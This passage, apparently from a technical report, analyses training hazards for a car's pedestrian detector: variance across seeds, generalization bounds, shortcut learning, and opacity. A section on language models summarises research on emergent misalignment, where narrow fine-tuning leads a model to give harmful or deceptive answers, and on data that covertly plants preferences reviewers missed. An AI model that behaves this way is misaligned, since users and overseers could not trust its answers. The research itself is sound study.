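This variation shrinks as the test set grows. Any variance beyond it means some runs are really better than others, and Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the real variance. After 64 passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, but the estimated real standard deviation was 0.033.

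The same method also revealed exceptions.

| Training | Test data | Runs | Estimated real standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | Same kind of photographs | 60,000 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | Same kind of photographs | 60,000 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, a larger photograph collection | Same kind of photographs | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet | Sketches of the same objects | 1,000 | 0.257 |
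| Fine-tuning the language model BERT-base | Same kind of sentence pairs | 1,000 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning the larger BERT-large | Same kind of sentence pairs | 1,000 | 2.08 |

The observed spread across runs can hide differences in real variance. When Jordan raised the CIFAR-10 learning rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance rose fivefold.

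### Evidence from language models

Apart from the two runs with loss spikes, Van der Wal and colleagues' models of the same size reached similar overall accuracy whatever the seed. Their answers to individual questions agreed much less. Agreement between models, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%. These are small models that make many mistakes, so frequent disagreement is unsurprising, and the figure should not be applied to much larger models.

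Fine-tuning is often less stable. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on each of several datasets. On one dataset, accuracy barely changed between runs (mean 0.510, standard deviation 0.022), but recall, the share of true cases that the model found, varied widely (mean 0.590, standard deviation 0.256). In one run the model found no true cases. Accuracy of about one half suggests that the models had hardly learned the task, which makes large swings more likely. Still, a pedestrian detector's miss rate is one minus its recall, so a team that compared runs only by accuracy could overlook a large change in H1.

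*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures how harmful models' answers are after fine-tuning each model five times on the same data with different seeds. Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Averages can also hide a few unstable tasks among many stable ones. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds across 3,264 combinations of grammatical test and training condition, with learning scores from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.160. The tests with the largest gaps tended to be ones where the models did poorly. A team short of time could therefore start its checks with the conditions in which its detector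 is already weak.

### Rare inputs

Jordan's results suggest that developers can usually train once and ignore small differences in the total score. D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests suggest that models with equal scores can behave very differently where it matters. These findings are compatible because Jordan's small figure is an average over all inputs, which can stay small even when models differ greatly on a small group of them.

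Suppose results vary between runs on only one group of inputs. An overall standard deviation of 0.033 points then allows a standard deviation within the group of about 1.7 points if it makes up 1 input in 50, or 33 points if it makes up 1 in 1,000. On data like Jordan's, results on a very rare group can therefore vary widely, but results on a fairly common group can't vary much unless those on another group vary in the opposite direction, as happened with detectors A and B.

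Jordan found evidence against such hidden groups in CIFAR-10. Errors within a hidden group would be correlated, so a run that missed one person in dark clothing would tend to miss the others too. Among nearly 50 million pairs of CIFAR-10 test photographs, only five pairs departed from independence by two points or more. But CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of training photographs in all ten classes. In the braking example, people in dark clothing at night appear in 1 in 1,000 training images and 1 in 50 validation encounters. This resembles the mismatch between training and test data where Jordan found much larger real differences between runs.

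In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained from different seeds come to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. The researchers measured differences in predicted probabilities rather than dangerous mistakes, so the result also supports the concern about rare inputs but doesn't show how large the risk is.

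Jordan's reading is the better default for the overall miss rate, so a developer should not prefer one detector over another because it missed 80 encounters instead of 84. Until measurements show otherwise, though, the analyst should assume that runs may really differ on rare inputs that can lead to H1 or H2.

### Testing with several seeds

Like the retraining test, a multi-seed test uses repeated runs, but it checks many conditions at once, before anyone has noticed a particular failure. The number of runs depends on what the team wants to learn.

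| Runs | Chance of seeing a defect that affects 1 run in 10 | Likely range of the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.8 to 1.3 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals and assume that results follow a bell curve. About ten runs are enough to roughly estimate the ordinary spread. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), an image network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.03 over both 8 runs and 80 runs.

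Ten runs are not enough to rule out an occasional bad one. Van der Wal and colleagues found two bad runs out of ten, but a random sample of five of those runs would have had a 22% chance of including neither. Testing a smaller, cheaper model is only a partial solution, because both bad runs occurred at the largest size and the four smaller sizes had no such outliers.

The car's hazard analysis should determine which conditions the analyst compares. For H1, they might include dark clothing at night, children, wheelchair users and heavy rain. H2 needs its own images of empty roads, shadows and signposts. Passing under one condition is little evidence that a run will pass under another. Jordan found almost no correlation between runs' accuracy on sketches and their accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings.

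The spread within each condition then has to be compared with the spread expected by chance. In the retraining test, five detectors missed 10, 60, 16, 44 and 12 of 200 people in dark clothing at night. They missed 28.4 people on average, or 14.2%, with a standard deviation of about 22. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation could be at most √(200 × 0.142 × 0.858), or about 5 misses, so chance does not explain the difference between detectors. With only 20 encounters, the limit would be 1.6 misses, or 8 percentage points, and smaller real differences would be hard to see. A team that checks a hundred conditions should also expect a few large spreads by chance, and test whether they recur on fresh encounters.

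The acceptable spread in results across training runs depends on the hazard. *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training* (2025) describes training as reproducible if repeated sets of runs give overlapping results with no statistical difference. This criterion is useful for checking an experiment but too weak for safety. A process that produces miss rates anywhere from 5% to 30% would still be dangerous, even if it met the criterion by producing the same spread next month.

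A better criterion compares the spread with the limit for the condition. If the limit is a 10% miss rate and the runs average 6% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 1 run in 40 will exceed the limit. The team may find that acceptable if it measures every detector before release and rejects the bad ones. For the detector that goes into the car, the measured miss rate matters more than the spread. The spread indicates what could happen in conditions nobody measured and how likely the next retraining is to go wrong, so a carmaker that retrains every month needs a narrower spread than one that trains once.

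Before any retraining, the team should also set a limit on new misses, meaning encounters that the installed detector handles and the replacement does not. A person should review each new miss, because two replacements with the same churn can differ in how dangerous their misses are. Missing sixty distant figures in fog may be tolerable, but missing sixty children near the car would not be.

### Fixed seeds and ensembles

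A fixed seed and deterministic arithmetic let a team reproduce a detector exactly. An investigator can then rebuild it after an accident, and a developer can check whether a code change had any effect. But repeating a run with the same seed only produces the same detector again, so it doesn't show how much detectors vary across seeds.

*Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a training method that removes the variation caused by initial parameters, data order and the graphics processor, so that independent runs produce identical files. Results still varied with the choice of training data. Across three divisions of the data, their standard deviation was 0.012 with ordinary shuffling and 0.031 with the fixed order that made the runs identical. Three divisions are too few to establish that the fixed order increased this variation, but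 they show that a training process can be exactly repeatable and still be sensitive to its data. If the carmaker adds images and retrains with the old seed, the results can therefore change as they would with a new seed.

Combining several models in an ensemble, for instance by majority vote, reduces the variation between training runs. If each run has a 10% chance of missing a certain pedestrian, a majority of five independent runs misses with a probability of about 0.9%. If each has a 30% chance, the figure is 16%. Voting changes nothing at 50%, and above that it makes a miss more likely. At 70%, for example, the ensemble misses about 84% of the time. If every run misses people in wheelchairs because the training images show none, the ensemble will miss them too.

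Ensembles can greatly increase average accuracy. Jordan's networks trained without image alterations averaged 87.5%, while a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. However, a car with five detectors has to run all five in time to brake. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists ensembles among the safe uses of seeds, along with measuring sensitivity and searching for a good model.

### EASA's stability objectives

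EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addresses these problems in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper uses "stability" for both the learning algorithm and the trained model, so an assessor has to check which one a report describes.

| Objective | What the developer should do | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Define stability and robustness measures and acceptable levels in the planning documents | Depends on the measures chosen |
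| LM-05 | Record training curves | A run that diverges |
| LM-07-SL | Provide evidence that training is reproducible | Different models from repeated training |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Different models after changes to data, initial parameters or settings |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained model's stability throughout its intended operating conditions | Output that jumps under small input changes, such as sensor noise |
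| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Failures in snow or fog, or on inputs designed to fool the model |

LM-11 comes closest to requiring a multi-seed test, but it does not clearly do so. EASA lists replaced data points, noise and labelling errors as possible sources of instability, and says developers may also consider random initialization, optimization methods and hyperparameter tuning. For reproducibility, it suggests estimating how much a model varies when developers resample the data. A developer could do all of that with one fixed seed and never see the difference between detectors A and B. An analyst who relies on these objectives should therefore add repeated runs with different seeds to the plan.

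EASA also sets no numerical limit. The developer chooses and must document the acceptable levels, which generally depend on the use. For a braking detector, the developer would state before training how many people in dark clothing the worst run may miss, and what the team will do if a run misses more.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still to come. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments on EASA's first proposed AI regulations closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. EASA has also put forward a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.

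## Poor generalization beyond the training data

A training process can pass every stability test and still produce bad detectors. For example, twenty runs with different seeds could give consistent results but all miss people in wheelchairs. The analyst also needs to know how a detector's error on its training images relates to its error on the road.

Let E_train(θ) be the share of training images that a detector with parameters θ gets wrong, and E_new(θ) the probability that it gets a new image from the same source wrong. The generalization gap is

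G(θ) = E_new(θ) − E_train(θ).

Nobody can compute E_new exactly, so developers estimate it from held-out images. Those images usually come from the same streets and cameras as the training images, and customers will drive elsewhere. If E_road is the error where people actually use the car, then

E_road = E_train + (E_new − E_train) + (E_road − E_new).

Suppose a detector errs on 0.2% of training images, 0.9% of held-out images and 3.0% of images on the road. Its error on the road is the sum of the training error (0.2 percentage points), the generalization gap between training and held-out images (0.7 points) and the further increase from held-out images to the road (2.1 points). Closing the generalization gap completely would still leave an error of 2.3% on the road.

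### Four ways to do badly on new images

Developers can tell the common failures apart by comparing errors on several sets of data, including slices. A slice is a subset of the data that shares a condition. The table gives illustrative miss rates for four detectors. The training images came from one type of camera, and nearly all the pedestrians in them are on marked crossings. Pedestrians away from a crossing make up 2% of the held-out encounters.

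| Failure | Training encounters | Held-out encounters | Held-out pedestrians away from a crossing | Encounters filmed with a new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 7% | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| Overfitting | 0% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Shortcut learning | 0.4% | 0.8% | 20% | 2% |
| Changed conditions | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1% | 15% |

In underfitting, the optimizer has not found parameters that make the average loss small. The developers may have stopped training too soon, set a poor learning rate or chosen too small a network. The training and validation losses level off at similar, high values. The cause is normally in the training process, so a longer run or a larger network should help. If neither does, the images may be too blurred, or the labels too contradictory, for any model to do well.

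An overfitted detector, by contrast, has a very small training loss, partly because the optimizer fitted details of individual images, such as the advertisement behind one pedestrian. The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off and then rises. Both the data and the training settings contribute to overfitting, so more images or fewer passes through the data can help.

Shortcut learning is harder to notice. A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what the developers wanted the model to use. The detector has learned to treat stripes on the road as evidence of a pedestrian. The optimizer worked as intended, because using the stripes lowers the training loss. It also lowers the validation loss, so both curves look normal. The problem is visible only in the slice of pedestrians away from a crossing, where the detector misses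 20% of them, which leads to H1. The detector may also report pedestrians on empty crossings, which leads to H2. The National Academies mention a real classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. The correlation comes from the data, but training determines how much weight the model gives it when the pedestrian's outline would work as well.

When conditions change, the detector receives images unlike those it was trained on. The loss curves do not show this, because they were computed without such images. The National Academies distinguish three causes. The training data may not cover all the conditions of use, or they may come from a simulator that differs from reality. In both cases the analyst should examine the data. The third cause lies partly in training, which favours common cases, so the error rises when rare cases become common. Detector B from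 the earlier example missed 30% of people in dark clothing at night and about 0.2% of everyone else. If the share of such people rises from 2% to 20%, its overall miss rate rises from 0.8% to about 6.2%, although its parameters have not changed.

### Why a low training error guarantees little

A program could store all 400,000 training images with their labels and output "no pedestrian" for any other image. Its training error would be zero, but it would miss every pedestrian in a new image.

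In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on photographs of house numbers. They added a penalty to the loss that pushed apart the networks' internal representations of images showing the same digit, but did not constrain the networks' answers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while accuracy on new images fell towards 10%, the level of guessing. Training accuracy alone could not have distinguished these networks from useful ones.

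Statistical learning theory offers a limited guarantee for a single model fixed before anyone looks at the n images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the model's error on those images differs from its true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 400,000 images and 95% confidence, the two errors differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

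But developers do not fix the detector beforehand. The optimizer selects it from a large class of possible models because it does well on these very images. A guarantee that covers any selection has to hold for every model in the class at once. If the class contains |H| models, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most |H| times as large, or 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and solving for ε gives the uniform bound on the gap:

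ε = √[ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ].

Suppose the detector has a million parameters, each of which can be only 0 or 1. The class then contains 2^1,000,000 models, and ln|H| is about 693,147. With δ = 0.05 and n = 400,000, the bound is √(693,151 / 800,000), or about 0.93. A detector that makes no mistakes in training is therefore guaranteed only to get at most 93% of new images wrong, which is useless to a team with a target of 1%. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 3.5 billion images, and real parameters usually have many more than one bit each.

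The bound is loose because it allows for every model in the class, including absurd ones that training would almost never produce. It also gets worse as networks grow, even when they generalize better. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares networks with about 100,000 to 4.2 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the test error fell from 2.62% to 0.82%, but an older type of bound rose from 148% to 947%. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it guarantees only what was already known, such as that the error is at most 100%.

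### What tighter bounds achieve

Shrinking the class of models tightens the bound. If the developers could restrict training to 2^1,000 models chosen in advance, so that 1,000 bits could identify any one of them, the bound for 400,000 images would fall to about 3 percentage points. Researchers approach this by compressing a network after training or by certifying a simpler substitute.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a network's error by using a substitute model. They bound the substitute's error, measure how often it disagrees with the real network on unlabelled images, and add the two figures with an allowance for chance. For a network with a 5.8% test error on CIFAR-10, their best bound was 17.4%, while a bound based on the size of the network's parameters was about 4 × 10²¹%.

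Göring and colleagues have since obtained tighter results. They train five extra networks, each without a different fifth of the data, and use the omitted images to measure three rates:

- how often a simple classifier gets an image wrong when it compares the network's internal representation of that image with those of its nearest neighbours
- how often this classifier disagrees with the network trained on four-fifths of the data
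- how often that network disagrees with the final one, which they certify on separate unlabelled images

The final network can be wrong only if at least one of these three things happens, so its error rate is at most the sum of their rates. For the best CIFAR-10 network tested, the rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for chance raised the total to 12.4%.

| Task | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
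| Handwritten digits, trained from scratch | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, trained from scratch | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifier on a pretrained network | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, nearest-neighbour classifier on a pretrained network | 20.9% | 23.1% |

These bounds are progress, but none is below 1%, even for handwritten digits. The tight ones also depend heavily on held-out images. Göring and colleagues place their proof in the hold-out tradition, and Bazinet and colleagues got their best result from a substitute whose error they could bound with a test set. An engineer can regard such a bound as a careful test with an explicit margin. The bound does not explain why training should produce a safe detector, and it assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones.

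Results for other kinds of model are mixed. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) obtains non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters by treating each token (a word or part of a word), rather than each document, as a data point. However, a bound that only beats guessing is far from meeting a safety requirement. In aviation, *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), a study for EASA, found that bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. An analyst should not expect a bound to replace testing of the pedestrian detector.

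### Shortcuts in medical images

Shortcuts are easiest to measure when researchers can test a model at a site that contributed no training data. For example, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and from Indiana University's hospital network.

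They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because the network could raise it by recognizing where an image came from. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore get an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs. Another network that Zech and colleagues trained identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

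They also tested the explanation directly, with training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one had about ten times the rate of the other, the internal score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia; the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The scores for the separate hospitals are firmer evidence, and developers could have computed them without any outside data.

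*Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites work by DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that COVID-19 detectors can rely on text markers and the borders of X-ray images.

Newer models still have this problem. Dawood, Branson and colleagues, in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, studied models that predict properties of a tumour, such as a mutation, from microscope images. The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer, according to *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a 2026 University of Warwick press release about the study. A model might appear to detect a mutation in the BRAF gene when it has learned to recognize another tumour feature that often occurs with it. Accuracy fell substantially within groups of patients who had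 the same status for such a feature. For some tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for a prediction from the tumour grade that pathologists already assign.

*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo et al., 2026) studied a model that marks where a surgeon can safely cut during gallbladder removal. Experienced surgeons usually keep their instruments and light on the safe area, so the model learned to use both as cues. When the researchers simulated extra light inside the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the model had marked as dangerous changed to safe. A trainee who points an instrument or the light at the wrong place could get false reassurance from the model.

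The data came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but this did not remove the shortcut, because surgeons everywhere work in much the same way. For the same reason, using the shortcut improves the model's score on a held-out test set. Protserov and colleagues instead compared the model's predictions on pairs of video frames that were nearly identical except for the position of the instruments. They then retrained the model with altered images and measured the agreement between predictions, where 1 means identical.

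| Change to training | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.873 |
| Two black tool-shaped patches pasted at random positions | 0.879 |
| One real tool image pasted at a random position | 0.893 |
| Two real tool images | 0.908 |
| Three real tool images | 0.897 |
| Retraining only the last layer, a general remedy for shortcuts | 0.872 |

Adding random patches of light during training reduced the share of pixels that changed from dangerous to safe, from 5% to 1.5%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly changed, so a team choosing between the two models by test score would have had little reason to prefer the safer one. The researchers have not yet tested either model on operations by less experienced surgeons, so the benefit to the people most at risk remains a prediction.

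### How narrow training spreads in language models

For the pedestrian detector, generalization means doing the same task on new images. A language model handles many kinds of requests, so fine-tuning it for one task can change its behaviour in others. The loss on the fine-tuning examples does not measure those changes.

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can lead it to give harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated contexts, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Their best-known training task was writing insecure code. Training only optimized the model to reproduce the code examples, and the change in its behavior in other conversations was a by-product.

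The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, separately on insecure code and on secure code. Its rate of unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose from 40.75% to 45.40% after training on insecure code and to 47.85% after training on secure code, so the insecurity of the code does not explain the increase in this case.

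Training for good behaviour also does not always generalize. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments by the AI company Anthropic on older versions of its model Claude. Training a model directly on situations like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas to almost zero, even though giving advice is a different task. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. A test score is therefore likely to overstate the improvement when the training examples resemble the test.

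Wang and colleagues tried to predict such effects before training. They ran the proposed training examples through the original model and averaged its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, without changing any parameters. They hoped the model would answer roughly as it would after fine-tuning.

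They tested the method on data that seemed unrelated to a particular animal, politician or place but could still make a model favour it. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
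| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor a language model that reviewed the data detected any of these effects. The new method predicted the right direction in three cases and the approximate size in two. For New York City, it predicted that the preference would rise, but the preference almost disappeared. The method's results also depend heavily on the chosen multiple, and the researchers reported the best result from a range of multiples. In a safety test, increasing the multiple from 2 to 3 lowered the predicted rate of unsafe answers from 52.1% to 1.1%, because too large a multiple disrupts the model's output.

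The prediction took about 450 seconds of computing for the panda data, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning. This speed makes it attractive as an early warning, but it doesn't replace the tests after training because it can badly understate the problem, as the 22% prediction for Reagan did.

### Controls and how they fail

Regularization, the penalty for large parameters, is the usual control for overfitting. In a common version, the developers minimize

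L(θ) + λ(θ₁² + θ₂² + …).

With the penalty, a larger parameter is worthwhile only if it reduces the loss by more than the penalty it adds, so the optimizer is less likely to fit details of single images. If λ is too large, the detector underfits. Regularization also does little against a strong shortcut, because a cue that works on thousands of images reduces the loss by much more than its parameters add in penalty. Zech and colleagues used such a penalty, and their network still benefited from recognizing the hospital.

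Early stopping limits overfitting by ending training when the validation loss stops improving. Zech and colleagues stopped after three passes without an improvement. Because the validation loss is an average, the rule can end training too soon for the rare night images, as in the earlier comparison of 10 and 30 passes. Early stopping cannot prevent a shortcut that also works on the validation set, because learning it lowers the validation loss.

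Rebalancing the training data is a more direct way to help with rare cases, but it is not reliable either. Galibert and colleagues tried two methods of compensating for unbalanced data in a drone collision-avoidance system, and neither clearly improved generalization.

Stress tests on separate slices of the data can reveal failures that don't show in the average. For the braking system, the developers could reuse the conditions from the multi-seed test and add pedestrians away from a crossing for H1 and empty crossings for H2. However, someone has to think of each slice and label the images for it, and failures can depend on combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 encounters would give only about ten per combination, far too few to check a limit of 1 miss in 100.

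Paired tests like those in the surgical study avoid some of the labelling. The developers could digitally remove the stripes from images of crossings and see whether the detector still reports the pedestrians. They need to know which cue to remove, though, and the detector may give the same wrong answer for both versions of an image.

Out-of-domain detection is meant for conditions that nobody tested. A monitor checks whether each image resembles the training data or whether the car is within its intended conditions, and the car slows down or hands over control if the check fails. The National Academies point out that a monitor that uses machine learning to recognize fog or darkness will make its own mistakes. Monitors that look for unfamiliar objects can also fail because a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If nothing in training required the network to distinguish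 a person lying on the road from a patch of shadow, it may represent both in the same way, and the monitor will be unable to tell them apart.

False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose 1 encounter in 100 is unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 90% of the unfamiliar encounters and 2% of the ordinary ones. In 10,000 encounters, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 198 ordinary ones, and misses 10 unfamiliar ones. About two in three alarms are false, and if the car brakes hard at every alarm, the monitor itself contributes to H2.

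Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not catch the detector that relies on crossing stripes. If a person steps out between parked cars on a familiar street in daylight, the monitor would detect nothing unfamiliar, but the detector may still miss them because there is no crossing.

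## Opaque behaviour and causes that cannot be traced

The developers cannot read the rule that their detector follows, because it is spread over a huge number of parameters and no single one represents a crossing stripe. If they could read it, they would notice that the detector relies on the stripes and could correct it before anyone drove the car. In a survey of AI for safety-critical systems, Perez Cerrolaza (2023) lists this "black box" nature among the reasons AI techniques have not been recommended for such systems.

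### Is opacity a failure mode?

Pereira and Thomas list lack of interpretability, although they doubt that it is a hazard. They include it because interpretability helps people justify a surprising result, find and correct errors, improve the model, and learn about the domain in which it operates. These are all things people do with a model rather than ways it could cause harm, such as a car hitting someone.

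Opacity makes other failures harder to foresee, detect and repair. In an FMEA, it mainly raises the detection rating, where a higher number means a failure is harder to detect. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Column | If reviewers can read the detector's rule | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | The detector relies on crossing stripes and misses people elsewhere | The same |
| Effect on the car | H1: the car does not brake for a pedestrian | The same |
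| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4 | 4 |
| Current control | Review of the rule, and a count of all misses | A count of all misses |
| Detection | 3 | 8 |

The team can improve the detection rating of 8 without making the detector easier to interpret, by separately counting the misses that occur away from crossings, but only if someone has thought that crossings might matter. Opacity does the most damage with failures that nobody has listed, which therefore have no row in the analysis. One way to account for them is to add a row for "the detector relies on a cue that nobody has tested" and give it a poor detection rating until there is evidence for a better one.

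Opacity can itself be a failure mode when a system must explain its output. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that proposes a diagnosis for a doctor to review. The doctor needs to know why the model chose that diagnosis over the others, so a system that gives no reason, or a wrong one, has failed. They accept a black-box model where no safety requirement calls for explanations. A driver who has to take over within seconds needs to know what the car cannot handle and what to do about it, and in their view details of the model's internal logic could even hinder the driver.

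Safety engineers have accepted opaque components before, such as the commercial processors in aircraft computers, which are so complex that engineers treat them partly as black boxes. They trust these processors because the processors have been widely used for years, the rate of reported defects has fallen, and the instructions they accept are strictly defined. Delseny and colleagues considered using this approach for machine learning and found it a poor fit. A detector built for one car has no such service record, and nobody can define its possible inputs as strictly as a processor's instructions.

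### An attempt to trace design faults to accidents

Delseny and colleagues, who came from research institutes and companies such as Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF, set out to analyse training the way safety engineers analyse other processes. This meant going through each step, finding where a designer could introduce a fault, tracing its effect on the system, and choosing a way to prevent, detect or mitigate it. They defined a fault as a human action, including a choice, that could affect the safety of the whole system.

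Their worked example is the choice of initial weights, the parameters that multiply a network's inputs and internal signals. A designer who sets them all to zero has made a mistake, and a tiny network is enough to show why. Let its score depend on

b + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, where h₁ = max(0, w₁x) and h₂ = max(0, w₂x).

If every parameter starts at zero, h₁ and h₂ are zero for every input x. The gradient for each v is proportional to its h, and the gradient for each w is proportional to its v, so all four stay at zero and only b can change. The network ends up giving every image the same score, which is the share of training images that contain a pedestrian. If that share is below the detection threshold, the car never brakes for anyone (H1), and if it is above, the car brakes all the time (H2).

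This fault is easy to trace, and any developer would notice it within minutes. Delseny and colleagues call the example trivial. The faults that matter are less obvious, such as choosing the worse of two sensible random initialization schemes when both lead to the same validation score. No formula predicts how that choice will affect which people in dark clothing the detector misses. The only way to find out is to train with both schemes and count the misses. Testing six such choices, with three options for each and ten seeds per combination, would take 7,290 training runs, and the team would still learn only about the conditions it had measured.

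The group concluded that determining how a fault affects system safety was "intractable in practice" because the training phase is too opaque and complex. It turned instead to eight intermediate properties: auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. An analyst now asks, for example, how the initial weights affect robustness instead of how they affect H1.

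For a hazard analysis of training, this splits the reasoning into two steps. Experiments can support the step from a training choice to a property, since a team can train with each option and measure robustness. The step from the property to the hazard needs a separate argument, which may be weak. Detector B, for example, could be perfectly robust to noise and still be dangerous at night. Delseny and colleagues describe the properties as necessary but not sufficient, and say it is hard to prove that any such set covers everything certification needs.

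The result also limits what an analyst can justify writing in the effect column of an FMEA. "Poor initialization leads to H1" is a guess unless repeated training runs support it. An analyst can reason through the effect of a missing penalty in a reward function, because the penalty changes the training objective. But initial weights, batch size and data order mostly change the route the optimizer takes, and their effects are hard to predict by reasoning alone.

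"Intractable in practice" describes experience, in a paper presented as a snapshot of work in progress. It leaves open whether someone could do better with more computing power or better theory. But five years later, researchers who approached the problem from the opposite direction met much the same obstacle.

### Working backward from a model to an intention

After an accident, investigators want to know why a model behaved as it did and who is responsible. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces that an AI project leaves and ask which of them investigators can analyse with existing techniques. They conclude that nobody can reliably trace a training choice to an intention. Developers still largely try different configurations and keep the one that works best, so there may be no deeper reason for a setting. Investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour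 alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it simply emerged.

Suppose an investigator finds in the configuration file that the carmaker halved the weight of night images in the loss. The file does not show whether the person who made the change wanted to hide a weakness, was trying to reduce false alarms, or just kept the run with the best score. It also does not show whether the change caused the miss. Staeves and colleagues judge that investigators can obtain training settings, metrics and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) by established means, but need new techniques to work out what effect the settings had.

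They therefore advise investigators to start with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and to examine the model itself often only as a last resort. They tried their catalogue on the public file of the investigation into the fatal Uber accident in Tempe. Many items in the file are conventional, such as procedures for calibrating sensors and engaging the automation, a policy on mobile phones, and hiring standards. The catalogue was usable in this case, but a single case does not show that it is complete.

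With little effort, developers can write down the reason for each choice when they make it, since nobody can recover that reason later from the model's parameters. They can also keep the seed, the data version and the checkpoints.

### Repair without a line of code

A programmer who corrects a faulty line in the brake controller can look up which other functions use it. The developers can repair the detector only by changing the data, the loss or the settings and retraining it, which changes parameters that affect its output for every image.

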